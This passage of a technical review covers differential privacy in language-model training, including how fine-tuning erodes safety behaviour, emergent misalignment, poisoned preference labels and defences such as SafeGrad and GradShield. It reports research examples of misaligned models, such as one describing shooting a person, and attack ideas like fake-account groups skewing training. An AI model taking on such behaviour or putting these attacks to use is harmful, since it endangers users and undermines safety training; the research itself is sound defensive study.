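Zhang and colleagues' summarization test used 50 comparisons from each of 1,800 people. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those the same model wrote before preference training. At ε = 3, every private method they tested won less than half the time. For Gemma-2-2B, AUP-RLHF's win rate rose from 39% at ε = 3 to 63% at ε = 8. Preference training with person-level protection was therefore useful only with a weak formal guarantee, since ε = 8 allows an observer's confidence to rise from 50% to 99.97%.

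AUP-RLHF's advantage also depended on the privacy budget, ε. At ε = 8 with 50 comparisons per person, its noise was 0.19, compared with 0.75 for clipping each person's average. At ε = 1 the two noise levels were almost equal, at 2.43 for AUP-RLHF and 2.40 for clipping.

In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) report much better results for protecting single comparisons. They trained three models with DPO and an optimizer called DP-AdamW, then scored the models' answers to 300 prompts with a separate reward model.

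| Model | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1.44 | 1.37 | 1.53 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| GPT-2 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.45 |

These results are weak evidence that preference training can be made private with little loss in performance. Privacy barely lowers the reported scores at ε = 3 and above, but the published algorithm clips the average gradient of a batch, which does not limit how much each comparison contributes to that average. The scores at ε = 0 are also odd. That budget would require infinite noise, which should ruin a model, yet all three models score higher there than at ε = 1.

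### Privacy and corrupted labels together

Some labels are false because of carelessness or an attack. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and then change at most a fraction α of the labels to any value, where α is below one half. The corruption can happen before the labels are randomized for privacy, as when a rater lies, or afterwards, as when someone tampers with the stored labels.

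Their theory assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of known features. If the comparisons cover all the features well, the error in the estimated weights is at most about

K(α + c(ε)/√n) when corruption comes first, and

K(c(ε) α + c(ε)/√n) when privacy comes first.

Here n is the number of comparisons, K collects the remaining constants, and c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). The factor c(ε) is 1.3 at ε = 2, 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. More data shrinks the second term in each bound but not the first, so the error from corruption remains. When the data cover the features poorly, √α replaces α.

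To see why the order matters, suppose every rater prefers answer A to answer B and the attacker controls 5% of the labels. At ε = 0.1, randomized response keeps 52.5% of labels and reverses 47.5%.

If the attacker acts before randomization, 95% of the labels favour A after the attack and about 52.2% after randomization. Correcting for the known rate of reversal recovers the 95%. If the attacker acts after randomization, the attack lowers the share of labels favouring A from 52.5% to 47.5%. That is the share expected if every rater preferred B, so the correction turns unanimous support for A into unanimous support for B. Randomization shrinks the true signal and any earlier corruption by the same factor, and the correction restores both to their original size. Randomization does not shrink later corruption, so the correction makes it twenty times larger.

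Without corruption, the factor c(ε) matches a lower bound that Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan proved in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023), so no algorithm can avoid it in general. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the extra c(ε) for late corruption is also unavoidable when coverage is good.

They tested the prediction on GPT-2 Large, which does not satisfy the theory's assumptions, using 1,697 synthetic comparisons between high-risk and low-risk financial advice. The corrected loss worked better when corruption came before privacy than after it, and the gap widened as ε fell. The corrected loss also beat ordinary DPO on private labels. Even when privacy was not needed, reversing about 27% of the labels and correcting for it gave better results than ordinary DPO, perhaps because the noise reduced overfitting on the small dataset.

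In *Square χPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to more general models, including neural networks. They replace the logistic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which cannot exceed 1. They also study *central* privacy, where a trusted developer sees the raw comparisons and protects only the trained model. Corruption can then happen only before the privacy step, and the errors from corruption and privacy add up.

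As a side effect, training with the squared loss nearly ignores labels that strongly contradict the scores. A label that contradicts them by 4 points gets a weight of 0.035 under the squared loss, compared with 0.98 under the logistic loss. This is helpful if an attacker wrote the label but harmful if it records a real minority view.

### An equal say can still leave a minority with nothing

Preference training can almost eliminate an answer that many people prefer, even when every rater has an equal say. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to a prompt, 40% prefer B, and each supplies one comparison. The logistic loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.6, where Δ is A's score minus B's, so Δ = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the reference model's odds of giving A rather than B by e^(Δ/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If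 the reference model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time it gives either one.

Methods that remove outliers can eliminate a minority's influence completely. Suppose AUP-RLHF draws a batch of 100 people, where 90 have similar preferences, 10 consistently disagree with them, and the two groups' gradients are more than 2τ apart. Each of the 10 is close to only 10 people, fewer than half the batch, so the method drops them all. With a split of 80 to 20, the batch would normally fail the check in the second step, and training would stop. The theory behind the method rules out such minorities by assuming that all raters share one underlying set of preferences.

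Disagreement of this kind may be common. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on locally contested matters. Each prompt had three answers and was judged by three people, who could accept any number of them. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. On 79% of prompts, two or more answers had majority support, meaning the support of at least two of the three people, but choosing a single winner keeps only one. The answer listed third won on only 14 prompts, although it had majority support on 73.

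The 79% calls for some caution because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had several answers with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence that they found different answers valid. The researchers did not train a model on these judgments.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained models, though only to classify posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Three raters had labelled each post. A classifier trained on the majority label was 80% accurate when the three agreed and 58% accurate when they did not. On disputed posts, 29% of its predictions matched a minority label. Training on each label's share of the votes raised this only to 31%, and so did giving each rater a separate output. The researchers averaged those outputs to make a prediction,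 which pooled the raters' views again.

*MaxMin-RLHF* tries to protect minorities by training a separate reward model for each group of raters. It then seeks the language model π that maximizes

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where r_u is the reward model for group u, E is the average over prompts and answers, and KL measures how far the model has moved from the reference. Training therefore concentrates on whichever group is worst off.

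This works poorly for a small group, because its reward model has few comparisons to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) instead train one shared layer on everyone's comparisons and give each group its own weights on top. They tested both methods with simulated groups. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In the mathematics task, everyone valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed ones. The table shows the average score by the minority's standards.

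| Minority share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was very small. In mathematics, separate reward models did better than sharing once the minority supplied 15% of the data. Both methods scored well below MaxMin using the groups' true preferences, which reached 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

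Group-aware objectives also conflict with a cap on each person's influence. In a group of ten raters, each has about a tenth of the say over the group's reward model, even if the full dataset includes 100,000 people. Hiding one rater's contribution takes as much noise in a group of ten as in a group of 1,000, but in the smaller group the noise is 100 times larger relative to the group's combined signal. Attackers could also exploit group-aware training by creating ten fake accounts that pass as a distinct group and reject almost every answer. Those accounts could become the worst-off group, and training would then concentrate on pleasing them.

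## Whether values survive further training

Developers who train a model to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly usually want this behaviour to survive further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often weakens it, even when the new data look harmless. Capping each example's influence could prevent much of the weakening if a few unusual examples cause it, but not if thousands of ordinary examples cause it together.

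### Stable behaviour and small parameter changes

*Value stability* means that a model's refusals, honesty and general conduct stay much the same after further training. Researchers measure refusals by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. They test honesty with questions that invite common misconceptions, and conduct with open-ended prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, asked models to complete 240 sentences, including one about what the model would do to someone who betrayed its trust. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure computer code answered that it would end the friendship, while a version fine-tuned on insecure code described tracking the person down and shooting them.

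Schreiber and Goldstein compare these two versions with each other because almost any fine-tuning makes a model behave slightly worse. If they compared the insecure version only with the original model, they would also attribute that general decline to the insecure code.

A small change in a model's parameters does not guarantee that its values stay stable. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that when a model's parameters are moved in a random direction, general ability declines gradually, while refusals stay almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapse. Two changes of similar size can therefore have very different effects on refusals, depending on how close the model already was to the point where they collapse.

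A model can also stop refusing because a small part of it has changed. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model extra training in refusing, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless instructions. The fine-tuned model complied with many harmful requests. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same harmful prompts and copied the original's internal state after the last layer into the fine-tuned model. This restored 97% of the original's preference for starting with a refusal rather than compliance. Earlier layers of the fine-tuned model still carried a signal for refusing, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it.

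### Do a few examples cause the damage?

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a few examples matter most. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.18 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 before fine-tuning, 1.21 after training on 100 random harmless examples, and 3.71 after training on 100 harmless-looking examples with high self-influence.

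Bach and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when they fine-tuned models on different fifths of a set of 15,000 harmless instructions. Qwen-2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the fifth with the longest gradients, to 12.7% after a random fifth, and to 5.8% after the fifth with gradients closest to the median length. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 3.2% to 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9% respectively.

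The examples with the longest gradients were mostly ordinary tasks whose expected answers differed in form from the model's usual answers. Bach and colleagues suggest that training on them partly reverses alignment training. This training left the models' word probabilities closer to those of the pretrained model, and further from those of the aligned model, than training on the middle fifth of examples by gradient length did. But training on the middle fifth also raised the attack success rate, so examples with long gradients cannot account for all the damage.

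Guo and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety even without outliers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random examples from a harmless dataset, and its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 76.2%. When they instead chose the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the rate still reached 52.7%. A second method of choosing low-conflict examples gave 66.7%. In a version of the model that had received extensive refusal training, the second method's examples led to a higher rate than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

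According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), fine-tuning can teach a model to comply with requests it would previously have refused. The model may learn this from harmless requests and then apply it to harmful ones, which could explain how ordinary data weaken its refusals.

Training on 100 random examples had almost no effect in Guan and colleagues' experiment but destroyed most refusals in Guo and colleagues'. The two experiments used different models and different training. Guo and colleagues updated all the parameters and made five passes through the data. When they used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, 100 examples gave an attack success rate of only 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the rate rose to 44.8%, and LoRA's protection was largely gone.

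Older results also show that training settings matter. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on a harmless dataset in batches of 32. The model's harmfulness score was 2.05 with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.73 with 5 × 10⁻⁵. Outliers may therefore matter most when training is gentle, because aggressive training can damage refusals with almost any data.

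### Many examples that push the same way

In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example behaves badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on about 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The examples contained no violence or hatred, but the models later gave malicious advice and expressed a wish to harm people.

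The effect doesn't seem to come from a few of the 6,000 examples. When *Follow the Gradient* used gradients to tell insecure examples from secure ones, the AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. AUC depends only on how the examples rank by their similarity to the model's later harmful answers, so a handful of extreme outliers among 6,000 would leave it near 0.5. The Mistral result must therefore come from a tendency common to a large share of the insecure examples.

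The timing fits this explanation. In DeepSeek-V3.1, Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant misalignment after 8 of roughly 40 training steps, when the model had seen about 1,000 insecure examples and had learned at least 93% of the task. Misalignment appeared only as the model trained on more of the same kind of data. Schreiber and Goldstein also confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned in both training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, although Kaczér and colleagues note that other researchers have produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion.

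*Subliminal learning* is an even harder case for a cap on single examples. It occurs when a model acquires a trait of another model by training on that model's output, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, which found that misalignment can spread this way. Someone who reads the training examples one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

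A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each example has a gradient of length 1, with a component of only 0.01 in a direction that all the examples share. The rest of each gradient points in a direction unrelated to the others. Clipping the gradients to a maximum length of 1 leaves them unchanged. Over 10,000 examples, the shared components add up to 100. The unrelated components largely cancel, leaving a sum of length about √10,000, or 100. The model therefore moves about as far in the shared direction as in all the others combined.

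### How far one capped example can move a model

Consider a run with 6,000 examples, batches of 32, one pass through the data, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a clipping length of 1. With plain gradient descent, one example can directly move the parameters by at most

10⁻⁵ × 1/32 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷.

If all 6,000 clipped gradients have length 1 and point the same way, together they move the parameters 6,000 times as far as one would, or about 1.9 × 10⁻³. If their directions are unrelated, they move the parameters about √6,000, or 77, times as far as one would. Clipping limits each example's contribution but does not control how closely the gradients align.

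This calculation leaves out an example's effect on later training steps. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates how much one example changes a model's safety score. The main term is the learning rate η times the inner product of the example's gradient and the gradient of the safety score. The error is of order nη², where n is the number of steps. Here n is about 188, so nη² is only about 0.2% of η. But the error also includes a model-dependent constant factor, which can be large if the safety score changes abruptly. The approximation is therefore least reliable near the point where refusals collapse.

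The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, while most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so if clipping makes every gradient ten times shorter, Adam's steps stay about the same length. Each parameter moves by roughly 10⁻⁵ per step, so a model with a billion parameters can move by about 10⁻⁵ × √1,000,000,000, or 0.3. Per-example clipping still reduces an outlier's share of the step, but the limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ no longer applies.

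DP-SGD's noise also moves the parameters. With plain gradient descent, a noise multiplier of 1 and a billion parameters, the noise in this run would move them by about 0.13 in total, about 70 times as far as all 6,000 examples could move them together. Most of this movement is in random directions that have little effect on any particular behaviour, although enough of it makes a model worse at everything. The distance between two sets of parameters is therefore a poor measure of whether the model's values have survived.

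### Tests of clipping

No one seems to have published a direct test of whether DP-SGD, or per-example clipping without noise, helps a model keep its safety training. The closest experiment is by Bach and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over the four stages and three repetitions of the whole sequence.

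| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Tighter gradient clipping | 31.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Examples with medium-length gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning used a clipping length of 1. Reducing it to 0.5 lowered Qwen2.5's attack success rate from 36.7% to 31.2%, and reducing it to 0.1 gave 32.4%. These differences are small compared with the variation of about 14 points between stages and repetitions. Training on a random selection of examples did as well as tighter clipping, and keeping only the examples with medium-length gradients did much better.

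Bach and colleagues conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the gradients. But they appear to have used batch clipping, so we can infer little from their result about per-example clipping.

Their measurements of gradient length suggest that per-example clipping could reduce the influence of the examples with the longest gradients, whereas the selection method removes those examples completely. They sorted 10,000 examples into three groups with average gradient lengths of 1.35, 3.89 and 16.77. If the groups were equally large, the longest gradients would supply 76% of the total length. Clipping at a length of 1 would reduce that share to about a third, leaving these examples as influential as any others. It would also shorten most of the medium-length gradients, which the model needs to learn its new task.

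Per-example clipping and batch clipping can produce different results. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) tested both on models that keep adjusting to corrupted inputs while in use. Per-example clipping without noise increased the average benefit of adjusting from 0.1% to 4.1%. The experiment did not concern refusals or honesty, but it shows that per-example clipping might help even where batch clipping fails.

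A useful test on language models would compare ordinary training, batch clipping, per-example clipping and full DP-SGD once each has learned the new task equally well. Otherwise, DP-SGD might seem to preserve refusals only because its noise kept the model from learning much. The test should also measure honesty separately, since a model can keep its refusals and still become less accurate. The title of *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) suggests that private training has this effect.

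### Limits on drift, direction and training time

Other defences, such as the KL penalty in the table above, limit the combined effect of the data. As in preference training, the penalty discourages large changes from the original model's word probabilities. It barely reduced attack success in Bach and colleagues' experiment, but it largely prevented emergent misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' tests. The results probably differ because of the data used to measure those changes. Kaczér and colleagues used the same examples that caused the misalignment. If Bach and colleagues also used their fine-tuning data, which was harmless, the penalty would have done little to preserve refusals of harmful requests, because the data contained no such requests.

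The KL penalty also prevents useful changes. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, it made models worse at learning an arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's. They cite a finding that misalignment can return after brief training without the penalty.

EWC and O-LoRA restrict parameter changes more selectively. EWC penalizes changes to parameters important for earlier tasks, and O-LoRA makes the updates for a new task perpendicular to those for earlier ones. EWC halved attack success for Qwen2.5 but hardly helped Llama. O-LoRA helped all three models, but it lowered Qwen2.5's average performance on the new tasks from 59.1% to 55.7%.

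### Mixing in good examples

A developer can instead mix safety examples into the new data. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) compares this approach theoretically with limiting how far the parameters move, and proves that adding safety examples reduces the loss of safety. The method can fail when harmful examples outnumber safety examples. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, some of them harmful, and used 100 safety examples for each defence that needed them. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful prompts.

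| Harmful share of the data | No defence | Safety examples mixed in | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 |

At 5%, there were 50 harmful examples and 100 safety examples, and at 25% there were 250 harmful examples and the same 100 safety examples. Per-example clipping would not change these counts. If it made all the gradients equally long, the outcome would depend even more on the number of examples of each kind.

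SafeGrad limits the direction of each training step. It computes one gradient for the user's data and another for a safety objective. If their inner product is negative, the user's data would make the model less safe, so SafeGrad removes the part of the user's gradient that opposes safety:

g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s,

where g is the user's gradient and s is the safety gradient. For example, if g = (−3, 4) and s = (1, 0), then g′ = (0, 4). The second entry, which has no effect on safety, stays the same. Clipping g to length 1 would instead give (−0.6, 0.8), which still opposes safety and also slows the learning of the user's task. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient itself to the step. Its average accuracy on the user's task was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% without a defence.

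SafeGrad's correction might be less useful when the new data are harmless. Yi and colleagues found that the gradients of purely harmless data did not oppose the safety gradient, so the correction would have nothing to remove. But Guo and colleagues found that harmless examples with little conflict can still destroy refusals. Any protection would then have to come from the safety gradient that SafeGrad adds at each step.

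Choosing the added examples carefully can also help. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, random examples of good behaviour gave moderate protection against emergent misalignment but made the models' answers less coherent. They improved on this by training several models to be misaligned and looking for good answers that these models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. For each answer they calculated

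(average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / loss of the aligned model,

with a small constant added to the denominator. An answer with a loss of 1 under the aligned model and 3 under the misaligned ones scores about 2, so it gives the model a strong reason to stay aligned. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the model incoherent on general questions, so they removed these. The resulting method gave the best overall results of those they compared. Unlike the KL penalty, it did not stop models from learning new tasks.

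*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found that reusing earlier data helps. It compared methods for keeping models from forgetting old tasks. DER, which stores some earlier examples and repeats them during fine-tuning, gave the best combination of safety and performance, and it still worked when a large share of the new data was harmful.

### Stopping early and blocking features

The simplest way to limit total drift is to train less. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, seven training runs on open models produced emergent misalignment. For each run, they found the last point before significant misalignment appeared. Stopping there kept an average of 93% of what the model would have learned about the task. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

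The researchers could not inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate instead. A learning-rate multiplier of 0.03 removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Early stopping works less well when the task is closer to harmful behaviour. When models were trained on bad medical advice, it prevented them from becoming generally untruthful in only 67% of cases. It can also leave a hidden weakness, since the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one when Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

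Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, limit particular features inside the model. They first compare a normal model with a misaligned one to find features whose activity changed. They keep those that can cause misalignment when strengthened in the normal model and reduce it when weakened in the misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they penalize any of these features that moves further in the harmful direction than in the original model, but do not penalize movement the other way.

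Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this on tasks such as giving wrong financial advice. They wanted the model to learn the narrow behaviour without becoming harmful in general, which is harder than keeping it safe while it learns a harmless task. Averaged over six subjects, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers became 2.72 percentage points more common, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.14%. Misalignment returned with much longer training, apparently because the model had begun to use other features for the same purpose.

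### Removing or weakening selected examples

Some methods limit individual examples according to their expected effect on safety. *GradShield* scores each example by the inner product described earlier, using a safety score that measures how strongly the model favours starting its answer to a harmful request with "I", as in a refusal, over "Sure". One such request is enough to score a whole dataset. If a fine-tuned model fails a safety test, GradShield removes the examples with the worst scores and trains again. Hu and colleagues report that GradShield kept attack success below 6% while preserving performance on the user's task.

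*Antibody* (2026) describes a gentler version of the same idea, which keeps every example but gives less weight to those that seem harmful, judging by what the model learned in its earlier safety training. Unlike a uniform cap, GradShield and Antibody try to limit the influence of only the examples that make the model less safe. They can fail if they misjudge an example, and someone must decide in advance what counts as safe.

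Even this kind of selection may have to cover a lot of data. *Follow the Gradient* applied a similar method to a dataset of 939,343 examples for training models to follow instructions. Removing the 20% that aligned most closely with unsafe answers, about 188,000 examples, reduced the success of one automated attack by up to 22%, with little loss of ability. The problem in this dataset therefore probably extended beyond a few outliers.

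### One example that restores refusals

Good examples can also have a very large effect. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired fine-tuned models by training them for 10 passes on a single example, which paired a question about bypassing security checks with a short refusal. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on database queries had raised its attack success rate from 0% to 15.4%. The repair returned it to 0% without reducing the model's score on database queries, and took about a minute of computing time. The same approach lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 12.4% to 0% using ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed.

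The repair also worked after deliberately harmful training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and the single repair example reduced it to 0%. For Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 23.6% to 98.5%, then fell to 16.4%. The method therefore mostly restores a model's original safety, so a model that was unsafe to begin with can remain fairly unsafe.

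Zhang and colleagues explain this by their finding that the gradients of safety examples lie mostly in a few directions, which are nearly opposite to those of harmful examples. A small update in one of the safety directions can undo much of the damage. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that the signal for refusing survives inside the damaged model. They needed 10 safety examples to reverse the effect of 100 harmless ones, and 50 to reverse the effect of 5,000.

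Differential privacy would rule out an effect this large if the repair example were one of the protected units. Suppose a model would comply with a harmful request 95.5% of the time without the example. If we ignore δ, the guarantee requires

0.955 ≤ e^ε × (probability of complying with the example).

At ε = 2, the model would still have to comply at least 13% of the time, and at ε = 1, at least 35%. Clipping alone would not impose this limit, because the repair uses a batch of one example. That example determines the whole step, and a developer can make up for shorter steps by taking more of them. In the earlier run, which used batches of 32 and one pass, the same example would have contributed only a small part of a single step.

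Developers who use private training could avoid the problem by repairing the model afterwards with further training that uses no clipping or noise. The privacy guarantee for the original data would still hold, as long as the repair does not use those data again. But this only works for behaviour that the developer knows to test and can write a good example of. It does not help if the only example of an important rule is in the original data and nobody has noticed it.

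## What the cap does to rare facts and small groups

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) explains why a learner often cannot tell a worthless outlier from the only example of a useful rare case, and calculates how much accuracy the learner loses by memorizing neither.

### Why a case seen once can be worth memorizing

Feldman's argument concerns classification, such as labelling photographs.

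1. Each class is a mixture of many *subpopulations*. Pictures of birds, for example, cover many species, seen close up, in foliage or in the sky.
2. The subpopulations have a long tail, so a few are common and a great many are rare.
3. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations therefore appear exactly once.
4. If the rest of the data doesn't reveal the label of such an example, the learner can get it right only by memorizing it.
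5. Memorizing the label helps with about 1/n of future cases if the subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n. It helps with almost none if the subpopulation is far rarer.
6. A single example looks the same either way, so a learner that refuses to memorize outliers also loses the useful rare cases.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. Half of all cases come from 500 subpopulations that each make up 1 in 1,000 cases, and the other half from 500,000 subpopulations that each make up 1 in a million. About 184 of the more frequent subpopulations and 500 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once in the training data. The 184 account for 18% of future cases and the 500 for only 0.05%. A learner could safely ignore the 500 if it could distinguish them from the 184, but nothing in the data identifies them.

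Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least

lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples it gets wrong),

where τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In the example above, τ is about 0.00027, so each once-seen example the learner gets wrong adds about 0.027 percentage points to the learner's error.

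Feldman also considers a case with 10 classes, 5,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common subpopulation is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 1,000 subpopulations then appear exactly once in the training data, and they account for about 3.7% of future cases. A learner that memorizes their labels gets all of these cases right, and one that guesses gets 10% right. If memorization can add at most 50 percentage points, the learner gets at most 60% right. Its mistakes on the other 40% raise its overall error by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with a lowest possible error of 1.8%.

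The same limit raises error more for a smaller group. If a second group is just as varied but supplies only 10,000 examples, subpopulations that appear only once account for about 8.8% of its cases, and the limit raises its error by 3.5 points. For a group that supplies 50,000 examples but has five times as many subpopulations, the increase is 3.1 points.

Label privacy, which hides only an example's label, causes the same loss at ε = ln 6, or about 1.8, because one example can raise the 10% chance of a correct guess at most sixfold. At ε = 2.3 the factor is 10, and this bound no longer implies any loss. But if a question has 10,000 equally likely answers, one example at ε = 2.3 can raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.01% to only 0.1%. A cap is therefore likely to limit the learning of specific facts, such as names and dates, much more than the learning of a choice between a few categories.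 Repetition loosens the limit quickly, since two examples at ε = ln 6 allow a factor of 36.

The argument depends on several conditions. Enough of the data must come from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n, and Feldman shows that the loss of accuracy is negligible if there are no such subpopulations. Learning one example must also improve predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. The worked case further assumes that the labels are free of errors and that one subpopulation's label reveals nothing about another's. Real subpopulations are often related, so a model may classify an unfamiliar bird correctly because it resembles a familiar one.

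Experiments on images support the argument. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking training and test images in standard datasets, where removing the training image made the model much worse at recognizing the test image. Feldman also cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who found that the images private models got wrong and ordinary models got right were outliers or unusual examples of their class, such as oddly written digits.

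### When even irrelevant details must stay

Feldman's result concerns labels. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021), Brown, Bun and colleagues prove that for some tasks a nearly optimal model must store almost everything about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one task, each subpopulation has a few fixed features, and all its other features are random. The learner must later recognize new members of the subpopulation. After one example, it cannot tell the fixed features from the random ones, so any feature it discards might be useful. A second example matches the first on every fixed feature and on about half of the random ones. If there are 1,000 random features, about 500 still look fixed after two examples, 250 after three and one after eleven. The learner therefore needs to store fewer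 irrelevant details as it sees more examples.

Brown and colleagues point out that these details are the most likely to be sensitive, because they belong to unique examples from small subpopulations. The researchers trained simple classifiers on artificial data of this kind and, by querying the models, recovered on average more than 97% of the details of examples seen only once. The theorem itself doesn't show that an attacker could do this in practice. It also assumes that subpopulations are independent, which is a considerable simplification for language, although the researchers expect weaker versions to hold without that assumption.

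### Why clipping falls unevenly

Clipping applies the same rule to every example, but it shortens the gradients of poorly predicted examples most. In a two-class classifier, an example's gradient has length (1 − p)‖v‖, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label and v depends on the input. If ‖v‖ is 10 for every example, a common example with p = 0.95 has a gradient of length 0.5, while a rare example with p = 0.1 has one of length 9.

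Consider a batch with 95 of these common examples and 5 of the rare ones, with a clipping length of 1.

| | Common examples, total length | Rare examples, total length | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 47.5 | 45 | 49% |
| Clipping at 1 | 47.5 | 5 | 10% |

If the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions, their sum favours the common group by only 2.5 without clipping, but by 42.5 with it. Clipping therefore shifts the average towards the majority, even though it leaves the common examples' gradients unchanged.

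If the groups' gradients point in unrelated directions, clipping makes the model learn the rare group nine times more slowly at first. As the model improves on the common examples, their gradients shrink, so the rare group's share of the update recovers and the model may catch up on that group with enough training. In private training, accumulated noise limits how long this can continue.

Two 2026 papers analyse these effects mathematically in networks with two layers. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derive an upper bound on the loss for each group. For a network of fixed width, and leaving out some constants, it is

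e^(−cΛγ‖u‖²T) × initial loss + 1/(Λγ√n) + 1/(ΛγF).

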